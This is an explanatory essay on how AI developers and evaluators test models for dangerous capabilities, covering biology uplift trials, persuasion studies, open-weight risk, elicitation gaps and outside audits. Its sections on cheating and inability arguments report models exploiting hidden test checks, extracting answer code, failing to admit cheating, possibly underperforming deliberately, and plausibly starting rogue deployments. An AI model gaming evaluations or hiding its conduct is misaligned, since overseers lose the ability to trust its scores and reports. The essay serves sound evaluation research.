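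The best public evidence is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone, without instruction, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Seventy-seven could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

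Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

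Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think AI was less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Unlike UK AISI, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more did better, though they could check this on only one task.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that text's inability to teach hands-on skill was only part of the explanation. One task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Bad advice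 from the models had therefore left many participants with no chance of success before their manual skill mattered. The paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so the trial is weak evidence that hands-on skill will remain a barrier.

### How much a trial can detect

Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. At the customary 5% significance level, each group then needs about

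n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two groups' results. The last term is the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 people per group. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial of that size could have detected. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they or their advisers expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

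The confidence interval is therefore more informative than the words "no significant difference". The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it, but the results do count against a tenfold increase. It's fair to conclude that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, though even a doubling of the success rate would matter if many people tried.

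The large ratios behind alarming readings come from written work, where a grader judges whether a plan looks feasible. The one sizeable randomised trial in a laboratory showed no comparable effect. A plan with fewer errors is of some use to an attacker, but it still fails if one critical error remains. Neither kind of trial provides much evidence about trained biologists who already have a laboratory, and they may be the more dangerous users.

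### Newer models and slow trials

Most of the exercises Anthropic has reported for its later 2026 models involve written plans. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that five teams of three drew up catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The results of a defensive exercise were more concerning. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, designed a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Six teams is a very small sample, but evaluators would worry about a model that could replace scarce expertise in a weapons programme.

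In November, Claude Mythos 5.2 brought a further modest improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders' and participants' estimates of how much the model helped are weaker evidence than a measured difference between groups. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher biological threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that this method will give advance warning when a model does.

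Anthropic no longer relies on a model's inability to reach the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company denies only that the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Laboratory trials are too slow to settle such questions before a release. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and its results came out almost eight months later, in February 2026. Two of the companies released new models before the trial ended. If an eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 had begun on the model's release date, 1 September 2026, it would have finished in late October. Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many tests, came out three weeks into that period, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)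 on 9 November. A trial can still show which obstacles hold people back, and evaluators can then check quickly whether a new model removes them, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is far easier to study with large numbers of people, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure the participant's opinion directly. UK AISI announced the largest study on 4 December 2025, the day it appeared in *Science*. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

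Training a model with ten times as much computation made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than a point. Larger gains came from further training aimed at persuasion, which increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and from telling it to fill the conversation with facts, which increased the effect by up to 27%. A model that combined the strongest methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average.

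The same methods made the models less accurate. Nearly 30% of the claims in that most persuasive condition were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues think dense information is what persuades people, and a model told to produce a lot of it apparently makes more false claims.

These participants were paid and had agreed to have the conversation, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people's attention. UK AISI also compared people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. The two results are compatible because the models in the *Science* study were instructed to persuade.

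More recent work looks at manipulation and whole influence campaigns. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested a model on about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it changed beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative messages can't replace a test on people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test in which a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test measures how well a model can organise a campaign, but doesn't show whether anybody would believe it.

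OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework now tracks only risks of severe harm that are measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through its usage rules, which include a ban on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm as a result.

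The evidence partly supports both sides. Models have become more persuasive gradually with scale, so there is no obvious place to set a threshold, which favours OpenAI's approach. But UK AISI found that small open models trained to persuade can rival much larger ones. Usage rules don't bind someone who runs such a model on their own computer, and a threshold that applies only to frontier models wouldn't cover it either.

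### Marginal risk

An uplift trial compares a model with the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to compare it with everything already available, including other companies' models. Marginal risk is the extra risk the release creates beyond what those existing tools already pose. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

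To assess phishing risk, for example, the assessor first specifies who would attack whom and how. The assessor then establishes how much phishing happens without the model and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, stop it. The next steps are to look for evidence that the model makes things worse and to ask how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. A model that writes fluent phishing emails may add little risk if fluent emails were already easy to produce and filters catch them by their links. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps.

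A common objection is that small additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row each make an attack 10% more likely to succeed, the chance of success grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, even though every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

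One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, so the comparison still shows the total uplift since then. A fixed baseline is getting harder to maintain because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers on the network, and four people in their internet group admitted to using AI anyway.

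Defenders of marginal risk can also answer that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equivalent. This is right about a single release, provided the other model is equivalent and as easy to use. But it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on defences, because that depends on the total risk. It also doesn't excuse the first developer to release such a model, because later developers then cite that release as the baseline.

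### Models that nobody can recall

The baseline changes most abruptly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off its filters. UK AISI notes that the developer also can't repair a weakness found later. Evaluators therefore learn little about misuse from testing an open-weight model with its safeguards on.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues tried to do what a well-equipped attacker would do with the larger one. They trained it further on biological tasks, with web browsing, and on hacking puzzles. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI could therefore argue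 for release on the grounds that the model fell short of the threshold and added little to what was already available. Testing a retrained model is much better than testing only the version that users download. But OpenAI had to make its estimate before release, and attackers can keep applying better training methods and tools for years afterwards.

Closed models give a rough preview of what open-weight models will be able to do. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hacked about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, open-weight models will match the hacking ability of a closed model released in September 2026 between January and April 2027. Restricting the closed model can delay wide access to that ability for about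 as long, giving defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked well on protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

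## Whether a low score shows that a model is safe

A developer that wants to release a frontier model without special safeguards usually needs an inability argument: the model failed the tests, so it cannot do the harm. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. Spelled out in full, an inability argument has four premises:

1. Any model able to do the harm would pass these tests.
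2. The testers got the model's best performance.
3. The result still holds after release and for the next model.
4. Outsiders have reason to believe the report.

Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would rarely fail it. Suppose evaluators initially put the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 20%, and suppose a model without the capability always fails the test. If a model with the capability would fail 10% of the time, a failure cuts the chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%. If it would fail half the time, the chance falls only to about 11%.

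### Whether the tests match the danger

A test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if a model with that ability would not fail it. Kinniment and colleagues tried to meet this condition in 2023 by choosing tasks that were easier than real replication. Even if a test overstates what models can do, failing it can still be evidence that a model lacks the ability. In METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), for instance, automatic checks overstated an agent's ability on real software tasks, since its code often passed every check but very rarely passed a manual review.

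In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results showed that a model was safe. The omission was most serious in biology and hacking, where the scores often looked high. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives OpenAI's o3 as an example. The model matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI observed that scores on the fourth were nearing the maximum. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 just below its threshold for helping novices make known biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached that judgement from the scores, or what score would have changed it.

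A developer can reply that written tests exaggerate the danger. Active Site's laboratory trial gives this some support, since models of the same period produced no detectable gain for novices. OpenAI may well have been right about o3. But because o3 had done well on the tests, OpenAI was relying on its judgement that a model could do so and still be of little use to a novice, and no longer on an inability argument. Readers had no way to check that judgement. Developers could state in advance what result would worry them, even if they withhold details that could help an attacker.

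### The elicitation gap

Evaluators try several prompts, tools and budgets and report the best score they get. The elicitation gap is the shortfall between that score and the best one anybody could get from the same model:

gap = S_best − max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores from the methods the evaluators tried. The gap can't be negative, so an honestly earned score is a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from random variation between runs. Nobody knows S_best, so nobody can measure the gap directly. Some of the gap comes from faults in the testing. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its own test runs and found problems including refusals and broken tools.

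Computing budgets can affect a score far more. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model may process in one attempt. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that when the institute raised the cap to 50 million tokens, about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only after the first 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average run cost around $10, so an attacker could easily afford the extra attempts.

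*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks. Models kept improving well beyond the usual computing limits in hacking, mathematics and some software work, but levelled off early on medical questions. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. In the hacking tests, the evaluators told models whether an attempt had succeeded. Real hackers often get that feedback from the target, but someone planning a biological attack on paper doesn't, so the hacking results may not apply to that kind of planning.

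The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first and lowers newer models' scores the most. The sevenfold gap equals 2.8 doublings, so at the 4.7-month doubling time the institute had estimated with small budgets, a developer testing only at the lower cap would notice about a year late that a model had crossed a threshold.

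More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit a cap of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet gained almost nothing when the testers doubled the cap. A larger increase might have helped, but the model may also have been repeating the same steps without making progress. Evaluators therefore need to check whether scores have stopped rising as the cap increases, and even then a different scaffold might do better. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform, which would make its score a poor measure of its ability.

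### When models cheat

Cheating can push a score above what a model can legitimately do, so the score is no longer a lower bound. METR's report of 26 June 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol is the most striking case. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden checks. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

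| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared suggested the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a task properly. The rule is riskier in an argument that a model lacks an ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and because breaking into a hidden test is itself a hacking skill.

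UK AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when evaluators asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

### How long a result lasts

A test measures what a model can do with the tools and computing prices of the time. After release, users build better scaffolds, some fine-tune the model, and cheaper computing makes long runs affordable.

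Developers also want a result to cover the next version of a model. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR judged that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or rogue replication. When METR tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no critical changes in the model's design or training incentives, so the earlier judgment still applied. But at recent rates of progress, such a judgment can't cover new models for long. Months later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

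Extending a low score to larger models is riskier if abilities can appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were almost absent from smaller language models but present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, because steady improvement can look sudden when only completely correct answers earn credit.

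If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a model with 80% accuracy per step completes it about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% accuracy, it completes the task 36% of the time. An evaluator tracking accuracy on single steps would have seen a gradual rise, but the jump is still real for someone defending a network, because the attacker has to complete every step. Schaeffer and colleagues' point is therefore a reason to measure partial progress, as UK AISI does when it divides one of its cyber ranges into 32 steps. It gives little reassurance to a developer who records only passes and failures. The assumption that steps are independent is rough, since agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

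Smooth trends haven't made forecasts reliable. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic that autumn. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR estimated Anthropic's overall acceleration at about 2. These forecasts were all too low, so a developer relying on a forecast should leave a wide margin below the threshold.

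### What outsiders can check

Most readers can't rerun a company's tests, so they have to judge the results by who ran the tests and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

Governments have done some of the checking. The British and American AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. A wider international network of institutes then tested AI agents in an exercise it reported in July 2025. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The British institute says the network mainly wanted to study testing methods, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could change the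 results greatly.

Shared software removes some of these differences. UK AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, freely available in April 2024, and McFadyen and colleagues used it to run all the models in their main experiment with the same scaffold. Anyone can repeat public tests this way, but not tests that use secret tasks or unreleased models. Researchers who test released models uninvited also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith testers from both.

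Invited testers get more access to a model, but the company sets the terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Outside evaluators got better terms in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

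State laws are starting to require some disclosure. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

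The most detailed outside review of a company's claims so far, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the review between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but paid no fee.

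METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Models still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

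Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. It refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full version. In the company's reply of 4 December, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify.

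The access did reveal that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause.

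In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, read the public report as showing that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't settle whether the threshold was crossed. They also can't support an inability argument, which would need the whole plausible range to lie below 2.

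### The charge of safety-washing

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" to describe presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. The corresponding charge against dangerous capability tests is that they give a company a reputation for caution even though the company designs them, interprets them and can overrule the results. Involving an outside evaluator adds to that reputation, even when the company controls what the evaluator may see and publish. METR acknowledges that companies it assesses have given it access and tokens, and an evaluator that criticizes a company could lose both.

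The reply to the charge that these tests are for show is that they have produced unwelcome results and changed decisions. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of them. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concluded, after tests of internal models at four companies, that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without the company's knowledge. A company seems to have little to gain from commissioning that finding for show. The charge is more convincing when a company keeps the decisive evidence to itself, because its published report would then look much the same whether or not it was sincere.

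### When a model passes

However good a test is, a developer can use it to argue that a model lacks a capability only if the model fails. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of research ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said it could not.

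A survey like this is a poor substitute. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also drew on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the wording and the fact that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could replace a researcher. By November, METR had estimated that this kind of speedup was happening at Anthropic.

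Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, forecast in early 2026 that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could be used to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Harder tests can postpone this, but they are slow and expensive to develop. Chan calculated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might pass the new tasks before the timing was finished. If a model does have the dangerous capability, a better test will only confirm that.
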